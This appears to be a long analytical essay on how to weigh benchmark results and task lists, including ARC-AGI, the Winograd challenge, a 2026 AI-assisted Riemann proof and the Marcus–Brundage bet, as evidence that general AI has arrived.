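
The third row fits the ARC Prize Foundation's reasoning about its own tests, in which a failure is much stronger evidence than a success. The last row describes a task that almost nobody expects any system to pass. A pass would be very surprising but only weak evidence of generality, because a general system would be almost as unlikely to pass as a narrow one.

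The starting belief matters too. With a likelihood ratio of 16, someone who began 1% confident that AGI has arrived should end at 14%, while someone who began at 50% should end at 94%. So two people can agree about a result and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

Real systems don't divide neatly into general and narrow, and researchers would draw the line in different places. The chance that a narrow system would pass the task is usually the hardest number to estimate, because it depends on methods that may not exist yet.

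### Why a second similar task adds less

A narrow system that passed the first task probably used a method that also works on similar tasks, so its results on the two tasks are not independent. Suppose 60% of the narrow systems that passed the first task also pass the second, along with 90% of the general systems that passed the first. That leaves 72 general systems and 27 narrow ones, so the second pass raises the chance of generality only from 64% to 73%. If the results were independent and the second task had the same pass rates as the first row, passing both would raise the chance to 97%.

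Some recent models show how large this overlap can be. In ARC Prize's *Results*, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on those of ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.81% on the same three benchmarks. Once a model has done well on ARC-AGI-1, a good score on ARC-AGI-2 adds little evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar game. The games provide more new information, although a poor harness may explain some of the low scores.

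### Landmarks chosen afterwards

Researchers watch many hard tasks at once. Suppose they watch 50, and each has a 2% chance of being solved by some narrow method this year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is solved this way is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Commentators may then treat that task as if it had been the important one from the start.

If an observer picked one of the 50 tasks beforehand, and a general system would pass it 80% of the time but narrow methods only 2%, the likelihood ratio would be 80 ÷ 2, or 40. A pass would raise a 10% belief that the system is general to 82%. An observer who waits to see which task is passed has much weaker evidence. A general system would almost certainly pass at least one of the 50, but narrow methods would do so 64% of the time, so the ratio is about 1.6 and the belief rises only to 15%.

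Looking at the whole list avoids this error. Narrow methods should solve about one of the 50 tasks, so if AI systems solved ten in a year, luck would be a very poor explanation.

### Chess

People chose chess as a landmark in advance. The mathematician Claude Shannon wrote in 1950 that a skilful chess program would force people either to accept that machines could think or to narrow their idea of thinking. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon suggested that a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellectual effort. Douglas Hofstadter went further in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), guessing that any program able to beat every human player would be generally intelligent and might get bored with chess.

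In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could do nothing except play chess. It used chips designed for chess to examine about 200 million positions a second, and scored them using rules that experts had helped to tune.

Hofstadter's guess implied that a narrow program had almost no chance of playing chess that well. The mistake was natural, because people need thought to play chess well and no machine had yet done it another way. Naming the task in advance did not help, because his estimate was wrong. Deep Blue's engineers knew how it worked, so nobody had to infer from its victory whether it was general.

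### The Winograd Schema Challenge

*The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) proposed a test of common sense intended to rule out such shortcuts. The test uses pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. A system that ignores the changed word gets exactly one of the two right, which is the score expected from guessing.

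The designers also wanted questions that a search of existing text could not answer. They rejected pairs in which one word revealed the answer, such as a sentence about women and pills that ends in "pregnant" or "carcinogenic". People find the remaining questions easy because they know about everyday objects such as trophies and suitcases. At a contest in 2016, the best program answered 58% correctly and nobody won the $25,000 prize.

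Three years later, systems passed 90%. The WinoGrande project paid online workers to write about 44,000 similar questions and used them to train RoBERTa, a language model that had already learned from a lot of text. RoBERTa then scored 90% on the original questions. *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that popular language models did no better than chance when they were tested without that extra training and got credit only for solving both sentences of a pair.

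Davis and Morgenstern, two of the three people who proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2023). They accepted that AI had beaten the test, but not that it had acquired the common sense they had meant to test. Their design worked well against the methods of 2012 but was much weaker against a large language model given thousands of practice questions, so a system had become more likely to pass without common sense even though the questions had not changed.

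The result was still informative. RoBERTa belonged to a family of models that went on to improve at many other tasks. An observer in 2019 who took the result as a sign that language models could improve much further would have been right, even though RoBERTa itself lacked the ability the test was supposed to measure.

### Dreyfus's first-step objection

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, objected to treating any success as a step towards general intelligence. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he argued that early successes often depend on features of a small problem and that researchers wrongly assume the same approach will eventually get them there. Borrowing a comparison from his brother Stuart, he likened this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

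The objection is that a system can get better without getting closer to general capability. A likelihood ratio can show that a system is probably better than its rivals, but observers also need some reason to think its method will continue to work on different and harder problems.

*Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a 2019 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about GPT-2, a language model that made mistakes when counting past five. Alexander predicted that a very similar program with a thousand times more data and computing power would learn to add large numbers. Later language models learned arithmetic and much else. Deep Blue's method led to better chess programs, whereas more training and computing power repeatedly gave language models abilities on new kinds of task. That record answers Dreyfus's objection better than any single pass, although it doesn't show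 where the improvement will stop.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that certain zeros of what is now called the zeta function all lie on one line. If so, mathematicians can estimate very precisely how many prime numbers there are below a given size. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of Riemann's proposal that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several different checkers.

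*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades. Yudkowsky accepts that one could reasonably suspect that the famous problems AI had solved happened to be easy for it. He argues that the Riemann hypothesis is different because it was the result people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. He expects the methods behind the proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI.

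The problem of landmarks chosen afterwards largely disappears if people named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, and there is some evidence that they did. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said in 2024 that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove it. Häggström remembered Alexander's 2019 essay as another example, but found on checking that it had named a different problem, P versus NP. In an older scenario, described in *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* and retold in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an AI asked for a proof turns the solar system into computing hardware. The danger there comes from the goal people gave the AI, and the proof is not a test of its generality. So the hypothesis had long been prominent in writing about AI risk, but there is less evidence that people treated a proof as a warning sign than Yudkowsky suggests.

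Forecasters had not expected a proof so soon. Days before the announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, though Mowshowitz cautions that many Metaculus users don't update their forecasts often. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050. But Anthropic had reported that Claude, in an earlier failed attempt to prove the hypothesis, raised the minimum share of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls telling a dinner companion the night before not to assume that a proof was years away, given what AI had already proved about the zeros. Anyone who had taken these results into account should have changed their mind less on 20 November, just as a second similar task adds less than the first.

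Mowshowitz quotes a report that the price of a bet on someone resolving P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within a week. If the starting price was sensible, traders treated the proof as evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 19, that this related problem would be resolved in time. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, though he also thinks the starting price was too low.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a prominent critic of claims about AI, finds the proof amazing but draws a much narrower conclusion. He argues that AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide the process. He adds that the work relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years building. No comparable resource exists for medicine or business. Marcus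 compares the result to Deep Blue's victory, an impressive use of computing power that did not generalize to much else.

Alpöge's account supports part of Marcus's argument. Alpöge chose to combine two ideas from a simpler problem and steered the work to a setting where they might apply. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and it proposed a crucial step that astonished him. The proof is therefore evidence of what an expert working with Claude can do, and a narrow system is more likely to succeed with an expert's help than without it. Marcus's claim that current AI could not have produced the proof alone is a guess, since nobody has reported a comparable attempt without such guidance.

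The comparison with Deep Blue is less convincing because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also write software and business plans. The proof's length, which Marcus also objects to, has little bearing on generality, and the original was an early draft. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed a version of 76,000 lines posted five days later.

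Marcus and Yudkowsky both connect the success to the fact that a computer can check a proof. They disagree about how much other important work a computer can check. Marcus sees little outside mathematics, while Yudkowsky thinks it includes the research that improves AI. Neither position implies that Claude can plan a wedding, which Williams gives as an example of a task that might remain hard for AI.

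Another response is that the Riemann hypothesis must have been easier than people thought. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that the best way to judge a problem's difficulty may be to look at the structure of its proof afterwards. Calling the problem easy is reasonable if mathematicians have a reason other than that AI solved it. Without one, no success could ever count as evidence. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, whom Häggström quotes, accepted that the problem might have been easier than expected, but replied that finding much better AI methods might also be easier than expected.

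### Attempts, failures and famous problems

News that a system solved a problem is weak evidence of how often it succeeds. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. OpenAI therefore reported solutions or progress on about 9% of them.

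The 9% result is hard to judge because these were open problems, and no group of mathematicians has tried the same 4,000 under similar conditions. It is also relevant to Marcus's point about guidance, because the model worked mostly from single prompts and made progress on hundreds of problems without an expert steering each one, though the Riemann hypothesis was not among them.

A checked proof is correct however many attempts it took to find. But the number of attempts matters for judging how reliable the system is and what a solution costs. A system with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 attempts. On a set of 68 open problems from Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra was the only model to solve two, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). Attempts cost up to $300 each, and further runs that did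 not count towards the score cost more than $220,000.

A list of problems chosen without regard to whether AI had solved them gives a fairer picture than a list of successes. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. If each problem had a 2% chance of being solved by a lucky narrow method, about two would have been solved, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

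The AI results also seem unlikely to come from a specialist trick for constructing counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The number of AI results is strong evidence of broad ability within mathematics. It is much weaker evidence about other kinds of work, because all the problems belong to one field and most of what helps with one problem may help with many of the others.

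### Reactions to GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with one of the two harnesses set off a similar argument. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the launch by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026) points out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that this was a claim about history, since Brockman had said only that people might one day see Astra as the start of such an era. That claim is hard to test, because no result in 2026 could rule it out.

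The foundation was more cautious. It said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was lacking, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Knoop considers invention the main remaining gap, because Astra pursued goals within the games but had not shown that it could invent important new concepts.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model a genuine advance but not proof of AGI. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track play. Marcus was pleased by this approach, having argued for years that AI needed such models of the world. The rules make the pass more informative than the score alone, because a system that writes down correct rules is less likely to have won by luck or memorization. Marcus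 thought the main unknown was how robust the ability was, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

Astra's other results gave his doubt some support. If Astra had become better at learning games because its general ability had jumped, its other scores should have risen sharply too. But Lee found that it led its predecessor by four points on Epoch AI's index, and Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put it only two points ahead on an index of programming tests. Pixel Magazine notes that it did slightly worse on bank customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. These tests may miss some of what improved, but a large, general jump would be hard to reconcile with so many small changes.

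Marcus also wanted to see Astra try ten tasks on which he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had bet at the end of 2024. As far as he knew, no AI had managed any of them. One of the ten is to translate arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check. Claude has since formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is a major example but does not yet show that an AI can formalize any published proof. The tasks were public before Astra existed, so Marcus did not invent them in response to it. But the list also includes Nobel-level discoveries, and Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several items look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. Failing such an item is close to the case in the last row of the table, where failure barely changes the chance of generality.

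Chollet moved his AGI forecast earlier, according to Pixel Magazine, which doesn't give the new date. In a Hacker News discussion that intenex began, he is quoted as explaining that he had expected ARC-AGI-3 to last about a year, depending on how directly companies targeted it, but Astra reached its score in about six months.

Solving the benchmark within six months is, on its own, modest evidence of faster progress. If benchmarks of this type took a year to solve on average, and each unsolved one had the same chance of being solved every month, about 40% would be solved within six months. Chollet's condition about targeting also matters, because companies may have worked harder on the games than he expected. He could still have good reasons to revise his forecast, such as the way Astra built its models of the games, but the six months alone would not justify a large change.

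### What makes a single pass informative

Researchers can measure the chance that a narrow system passes instead of guessing. Before releasing a new benchmark, its builders could pay ten teams to try to beat it within three months using systems built only for that benchmark. Suppose two teams succeed. A common rule of thumb adds one success and one failure to the record, which puts the chance of a narrow system passing at 3 in 12, or 25%. If general systems pass 80% of the time, a pass then raises the probability that a system is general from 10% to 26%. If all ten teams fail, the rule gives 1 in 12, and a pass raises the probability from 10% to 52%.

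The builders would need to repeat this when new methods appear. The 2016 Winograd contest was a rough version of this exercise, and its low scores made the challenge look much harder for narrow methods than it was three years later.

An observer should also write down beforehand what would count as a pass and how much help the system may have. In his remark about the Riemann hypothesis, Sutherland named a task but set no limit on human guidance, which is now one of the main points in dispute. Anyone making a similar prediction about P versus NP could specify whether an expert may choose the approach and whether the developer must disclose earlier failures.

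A pass is most useful when competing explanations of it predict different results elsewhere. If Yudkowsky is right about the methods behind the Riemann proof, AI should soon improve quickly in other fields with reliable tests, including AI research itself. If Marcus is right, progress in those fields should lag well behind mathematics. Results there would do more to settle their disagreement than a proof of another famous theorem.

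## Whether it is fair to add new tasks once old ones are solved

When AI solves a hard task, people who doubt that it is intelligent often name a harder one. Many AI researchers consider this unfair and call it the AI effect, meaning that people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter credits the idea to the computer scientist Larry Tesler and words it as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Pamela McCorduck's history of the field, *Machines Who Think*, describes critics who answered one success after another, including a good checkers program, by denying that it involved thinking.

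If critics can always add new tasks once old ones are solved, no result could change their minds. The usual reply is that solving a task can reveal that it was a poor test. After Deep Blue's victory, for example, people had a good reason to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence.

### Telling a fair revision from an excuse

Three signs that outsiders can check help distinguish a better test from an excuse. One is that the builders gave their reason for the new test before AI passed the old one. If a model passes a puzzle set in September, a critic who had called it a test of intelligence until then and now calls it too narrow has changed position, while one who had called it too narrow since March has not.

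The new test should also measure the same ability as the old one. Fresh arithmetic questions can replace leaked ones, for example, but poetry tasks would test a different ability. Finally, the old result should still count. The builders can keep earlier scores on record, for instance by linking the old and new tests on one scale, and say how much the old result changed their overall judgement.

The ARC Prize Foundation's second set of puzzles does well on the first criterion. The foundation had concluded that many of the original puzzles were of little use for measuring general intelligence, and it was already working on replacements in the summer of 2024, months before o3's high scores.

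### ARC-AGI-4 and invention

ARC-AGI-4, the next test in the series, is a harder case. Faisal reports that it will address what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones.

The foundation planned a fourth version well before it needed one. In March, before any leading model had done well on the third version, TBPN's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reported that there would be yearly releases up to version 5. According to ARC Prize, the foundation also warned at the launch of version 3 that saturating the games would not prove AGI. It is less clear when the foundation chose invention as the target. Knoop named it as the main remaining gap in September, after GPT-6 Astra had nearly completed the games, but ARC Prize's undated overview, *ARC-AGI Series*, also describes open-ended innovation as something only humans can do.

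It is debatable whether invention is the same target as before. The foundation bases its definition of AGI on the ability to acquire skills. The overview calls this ability a prerequisite for innovation, which suggests that innovation is a further ability. The foundation could answer that people learn to invent, so its definition already covers invention. But it has promised tasks that ordinary people can do without training. The new test continues the series if untrained testers can make the small inventions that ARC-AGI-4 requires, but if only a few gifted people can, the foundation will have raised the standard.

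ARC Prize has treated the old results fairly. Before launching the games, it expected that AI might solve them but would need many more actions than people. With the Provider Adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize reported that its expectation was wrong and called Astra a step change. It withheld the term AGI because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

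The foundation's description of the mathematical results of 2026 still risks the AI effect. In Faisal's account, the organisers said AI could now work exhaustively through open problems once people had formalised them, and gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example. They attributed the proof to the same abilities the games test, such as planning and exploration. By that description the proof was not an invention, although Claude proposed a step that astonished the mathematician working with it. The organisers may be right, but they classified the proof after seeing it. A definition of invention published before ARC-AGI-4 appears would let others check whether a future success meets it.

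### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

One way to prevent critics from moving the standard is to fix a list of tasks in advance. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage bet on 30 December 2024 on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. At those 10:1 odds, Brundage would normally need to be 91% sure of winning to break even. But both men also pledged to donate their own amount even if they win, so the winner in effect chooses both charities.

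The judges need not rule before the deadline, so the last column below is a rough estimate, in most rows from indirect evidence.

| Task | Closest evidence by December 2026 | Likely standing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or errors | Leading models do well on easy questions about pictures, but vision is still a common source of mistakes | Plausible |
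| 2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about plot and motives | The best model met every criterion on only 33% of tasks about long professional documents | Plausible |
| 3. Write obituaries and short biographies of *New York Times* quality with no invented facts | GPT-6 Astra made up an answer 51% of the time when it did not know the right one | Doubtful |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Astra beat the human baseline for actions on most ARC-AGI-3 levels | Probably met |
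| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Models still invent facts, but software can check whether a cited case exists | Plausible |
| 6. Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | The best model scored 67% on a set of command-line tasks | Doubtful |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | No comparable book, and AI prose is still weak | Not met |
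| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | No comparable screenplay | Not met |
| 9. Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician steering | Disputed |
| 10. Turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Claude formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Probably feasible |

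If the judges are generous and accept every task except the seventh, eighth and ninth, AI would have seven passes and Brundage would lose by one. The bet may therefore depend on whether the judges think a result like the Riemann proof is of Nobel calibre, and whether Alpöge's guidance was more than "little or no human involvement".

Like Forrester, a reader who commented on the bet objected that those three tasks demand more than AGI, since very few people could do any of them. Marcus and Brundage's own description of the list supports this. They say four tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two need expert ability, and four push the limits of the most proficient humans. A system that could do everything in the first two groups would pass six tasks, still short of eight.

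The threshold is easier to defend for the purpose they gave it. They agreed that eight passes would be strong evidence of generality but did not claim that seven would be evidence against it.

*2025 in AI predictions* also quotes an interim forecast by Marcus that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Forecasts like this make a list more informative than a single verdict at the deadline, because they show how quickly systems are solving the tasks.

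### A bet that its authors conceded early

An earlier list had a much lower threshold. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), Barnett and Besiroglu responded to a post that gave more than a 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. They listed seven events and offered to bet at even odds that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026. They also offered the same bet for the start of 2030, at 3:1 odds in their own favour. One person took the first bet at $500 each, and another took the second, risking $1,500 to win $500.

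Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, long before either deadline. Neither waited for two events to be confirmed. Barnett conceded because he thought he would very probably lose. He had also reviewed the seven conditions and found most of them weaker than he had believed:

| Condition | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in the MMLU exam | Guessing gives 25%, and scores were rising quickly |
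| A training run of over 10³⁰ operations, or on hardware worth $1 billion | The existing growth in computing would be enough |
| Over 90% on the MATH problems without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
| Over 80% on competition-level APPS programming problems | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Perhaps easier than he had been led to think |
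| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away at nearly human speed | Still a sound condition |
| A self-driving Tesla that makes less than one major mistake in 100,000 miles | Most human drivers cover more than that in a lifetime |

By 2025 AI had met the benchmark and mathematics conditions, while the two physical ones were still standing.

Barnett changed his mind about MATH and decided that its problems were easy just after a model had done well on them, which resembles the AI effect. His reason came too late to have the first mark of a fair revision, but anyone could check it. He had read the problems and found that some needed only standard mathematical software. The previous best score, 6.9%, had also made the test look harder than it was, because it came from a version of GPT-2, a small model even then.

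The result also led him to move his median date for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047. He kept the date that late because he sees a large gap between scoring well on benchmarks and affecting the whole economy. He wrote that when AI masters a benchmark, someone usually invents a tougher one, which he hopes comes a little closer to what people mean by general intelligence.

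The threshold also made the bet riskier than it may have looked. If the seven events were independent and each had only a 25% chance, two or more would happen 56% of the time. But progress in AI tends to raise many scores together, so the events were not independent, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

### A question that needs every condition

Metaculus has a list that works the other way, because a single system must meet every condition. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) asks for a system that can do four things:

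- pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots
- score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge
- beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The Metaculus question was still open in 2026, when the median estimate from about 1,800 forecasters was 3 September 2027. The median in an earlier snapshot, from 1,675 forecasters, was April 2027, so the expected date had moved about five months later even though AI was improving quickly.

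Blockchain News reports that in February 2026 Mollick counted all four conditions as met except the Atari game. *The Wire* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's digest of AI news, lists the Riemann proof as relevant to the question, but no proof can satisfy any of the conditions.

Fixing the list in 2020 prevented anyone from moving the standard, but it also preserved that year's assumptions, which can make a condition too strict. The limit on SAT exams in the training data made sense for systems that researchers trained on chosen data. A modern language model learns from a large part of the internet, where practice exams are common, so it may break the rule however good it is at mathematics. A fixed list can also be too lenient, because a system can meet a condition without having the ability it was meant to test, as the Winograd contest showed.

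### Ten forecasts for 2026

Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI forecasting, avoided a single threshold. In January its author chose two tasks in each of five fields, one with about an 80% chance of being done by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. *Hurtling through 2026* scores them as of 13 August:

| Field | Easier task (80%) | Standing | Harder task (20%) | Standing |
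|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
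| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

The stated chances add up to an expected total of five solved tasks by the end of December. By mid-August, the count was two on a strict reading and five on a generous one. The author concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected, with mathematics well ahead and logistics roughly on schedule.

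This method shows where AI has succeeded and where it hasn't. A single verdict would hide the fact that AI has achieved a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad but has not planned a wedding. The author also points out that every list of this kind is biased, because tasks that are easy to specify are probably easier for AI too. Defining a correct Olympiad answer takes a sentence, while defining good judgement in dealing with a caterer would take pages.

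### How the threshold changes the verdict

The table shows when AI would satisfy each of three rules on an invented list of ten tasks. In this example, AI solves the first task in 2023, has solved seven by the end of 2027, and solves the last three in 2028, 2030 and 2036. The last column is a separate calculation of how likely AI is to satisfy each rule if every task independently has an 80% chance of being solved.

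| Rule | Year satisfied | Chance at 80% per task |
|---|---|---|
| Any one task | 2023 | Over 99.9% |
| Eight of ten | 2028 | 68% |
| All ten | 2036 | 11% |

The rules give dates thirteen years apart for the same AI. The date depends on the easiest task if a rule requires only one, and on the hardest if it requires all ten. The real lists show the same pattern. Barnett and Besiroglu would lose their bet if two of seven events happened, and they conceded within two years. Metaculus requires all four of its conditions to be met, and its question has been open for almost seven years.

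A task can also contain a hidden threshold. Marcus and Brundage clarified their tenth task after Litt raised concerns about it. An AI must now formalize 20 papers from different fields without failing on any, though the papers are limited to those that build on mathematics already in formal libraries. A system that succeeds on 97% of such papers has a 54% chance of getting all 20 right.

### Wording, judges and tasks nobody attempts

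Even when the list of tasks is fixed, vague wording lets people dispute whether a task has been solved. *Hurtling through 2026* asked whether AI could write a publishable mathematics paper "from scratch". When AI began to settle open problems, its author thought this forecast had clearly been beaten. Others replied that AI agents could find the proofs but couldn't yet explain them well enough to write the paper. The wording allows both readings, and the author eventually called the forecast beaten in spirit.

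More exact wording also causes problems, as the Metaculus conditions show. Marcus and Brundage chose loose descriptions and gave broad discretion to a panel they both accept. That protects the bet from technicalities, but the judges will apply their own idea of what a Pulitzer-calibre book is. They may also mark a book down because they know a machine wrote it, which would reintroduce the AI effect. *Hurtling through 2026* used two AI models to help with the scoring, and they disagreed about whether an AI had organised a birthday party. Fable scored the task as probably done but undocumented, while Sol scored it as not yet done.

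The party is also a task that AI may be able to do but nobody has reason to try, since setting up the software could take more effort than planning the party by hand. Marcus and Brundage therefore let an AI pass a task that nobody has attempted if the judges believe it could succeed with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. They rule out using ten separate systems, each built for one task, but allow some tailoring. Judging feasibility is fairer to AI than waiting for a demonstration, but the judges have to predict a result, and a sceptic and an enthusiast may predict different ones.

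### What would settle the point

The simplest remedy for the bet is to run the missing trials. The feasibility clause implies a budget of at most about $10 million of computing for all ten tasks. The judges could appoint a team to attempt each task, publish the failures as well as the successes, and mix the books, screenplays and obituaries with human work so that readers don't know which is which.

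Before any model takes ARC-AGI-4, the foundation could publish what it means by invention, how untrained people performed, and whether it would count some well-known AI results of 2026 as inventions. If a model then passed and the foundation said that the tasks had not required real invention, anyone could compare that claim with what it had published.

Researchers could also measure the AI effect itself. They might ask three groups of experts to rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly success at each of 20 little-known tasks would suggest general ability. The first group would learn nothing more, the second would hear that AI had solved the task, and the third would also hear how. Suppose the first group's ratings average 8 and the second's average 4. The lower ratings could be reasonable, because the experts may suspect that the AI used a narrow trick. The third group's ratings would show whether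 they are. If the third group gives low ratings to tasks that special-purpose programs solved but an average of 8 to tasks that a general model solved without preparation, the experts are responding to evidence about what the tasks measure. If the average is 4 whatever the method, they are marking tasks down simply because a machine did them.

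## Whether benchmark scores predict performance on real work

A model that passes a hard test may not be useful to an employer, even if everyone accepts the test as fair. Researchers can check this by testing whether benchmark scores predict results on work outside the benchmark, a form of criterion validity.

Predicting performance on real work is a stronger check than agreement among tests, because tests can agree for reasons unrelated to the ability they are meant to measure. Suppose ten models take three bookkeeping exams, and their scores correlate at 0.95. This may be because some models are better bookkeepers, or because some were trained on the question bank behind all three exams. If each model then keeps the accounts of 50 shops for a month, and those with higher exam scores make fewer errors, training on the question bank can't be the whole explanation.

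Benchmark scores are useful for predicting performance on real work only if they predict more than the models' release dates do. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so someone who knew only the release dates could probably guess which models would make the fewest errors.

### Two tests of the same benchmarks

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examines whether benchmarks that imitate paid work measure anything that a general score misses. Zhu used a copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026, which covers 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each of which is one model at one effort setting. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work), and two tests of using software tools, one of them in banking. The other eight include science questions, coding and long documents. The main results come from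 the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis.

Zhu's structural test checked whether the economic benchmarks measure a separate ability. Zhu removed the part of each score that release date predicts, ran a factor analysis on the rest, and kept only factors larger than random data would normally produce. Only one factor met that threshold, so the economic benchmarks did not form their own. In the original scores, the main factor accounted for as much variation as 9.5 of the 12 benchmarks. The second accounted for as much as 0.9 of a benchmark, well below the 1.57 needed to keep it. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor, so a leaderboard that mixes old and new models partly ranks them by age.

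When Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors, the four economic benchmarks grouped together on one factor. But a test of broad knowledge and a hard coding test, neither of which Zhu classed as economic, were more closely tied to that factor than two of the four were. It is therefore doubtful that the factor represents paid work in particular.

The predictive test hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A model's average on those eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and its position on three factors accounted for 81%. Release date and model scale alone accounted for only 46%. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points, using three factors instead of the average reduces the typical error from about 7.1 points to 6.5. The gain is small, but its margin of error excludes zero.

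The tests give different results because they have different thresholds. To pass the structural test, a dimension must be large enough to stand out from chance in a table of only 96 rows. Extra information passes the predictive test if it reduces the error consistently, even by a small amount. Small differences in how well models use tools, for instance, might improve predictions without being large enough to form a factor.

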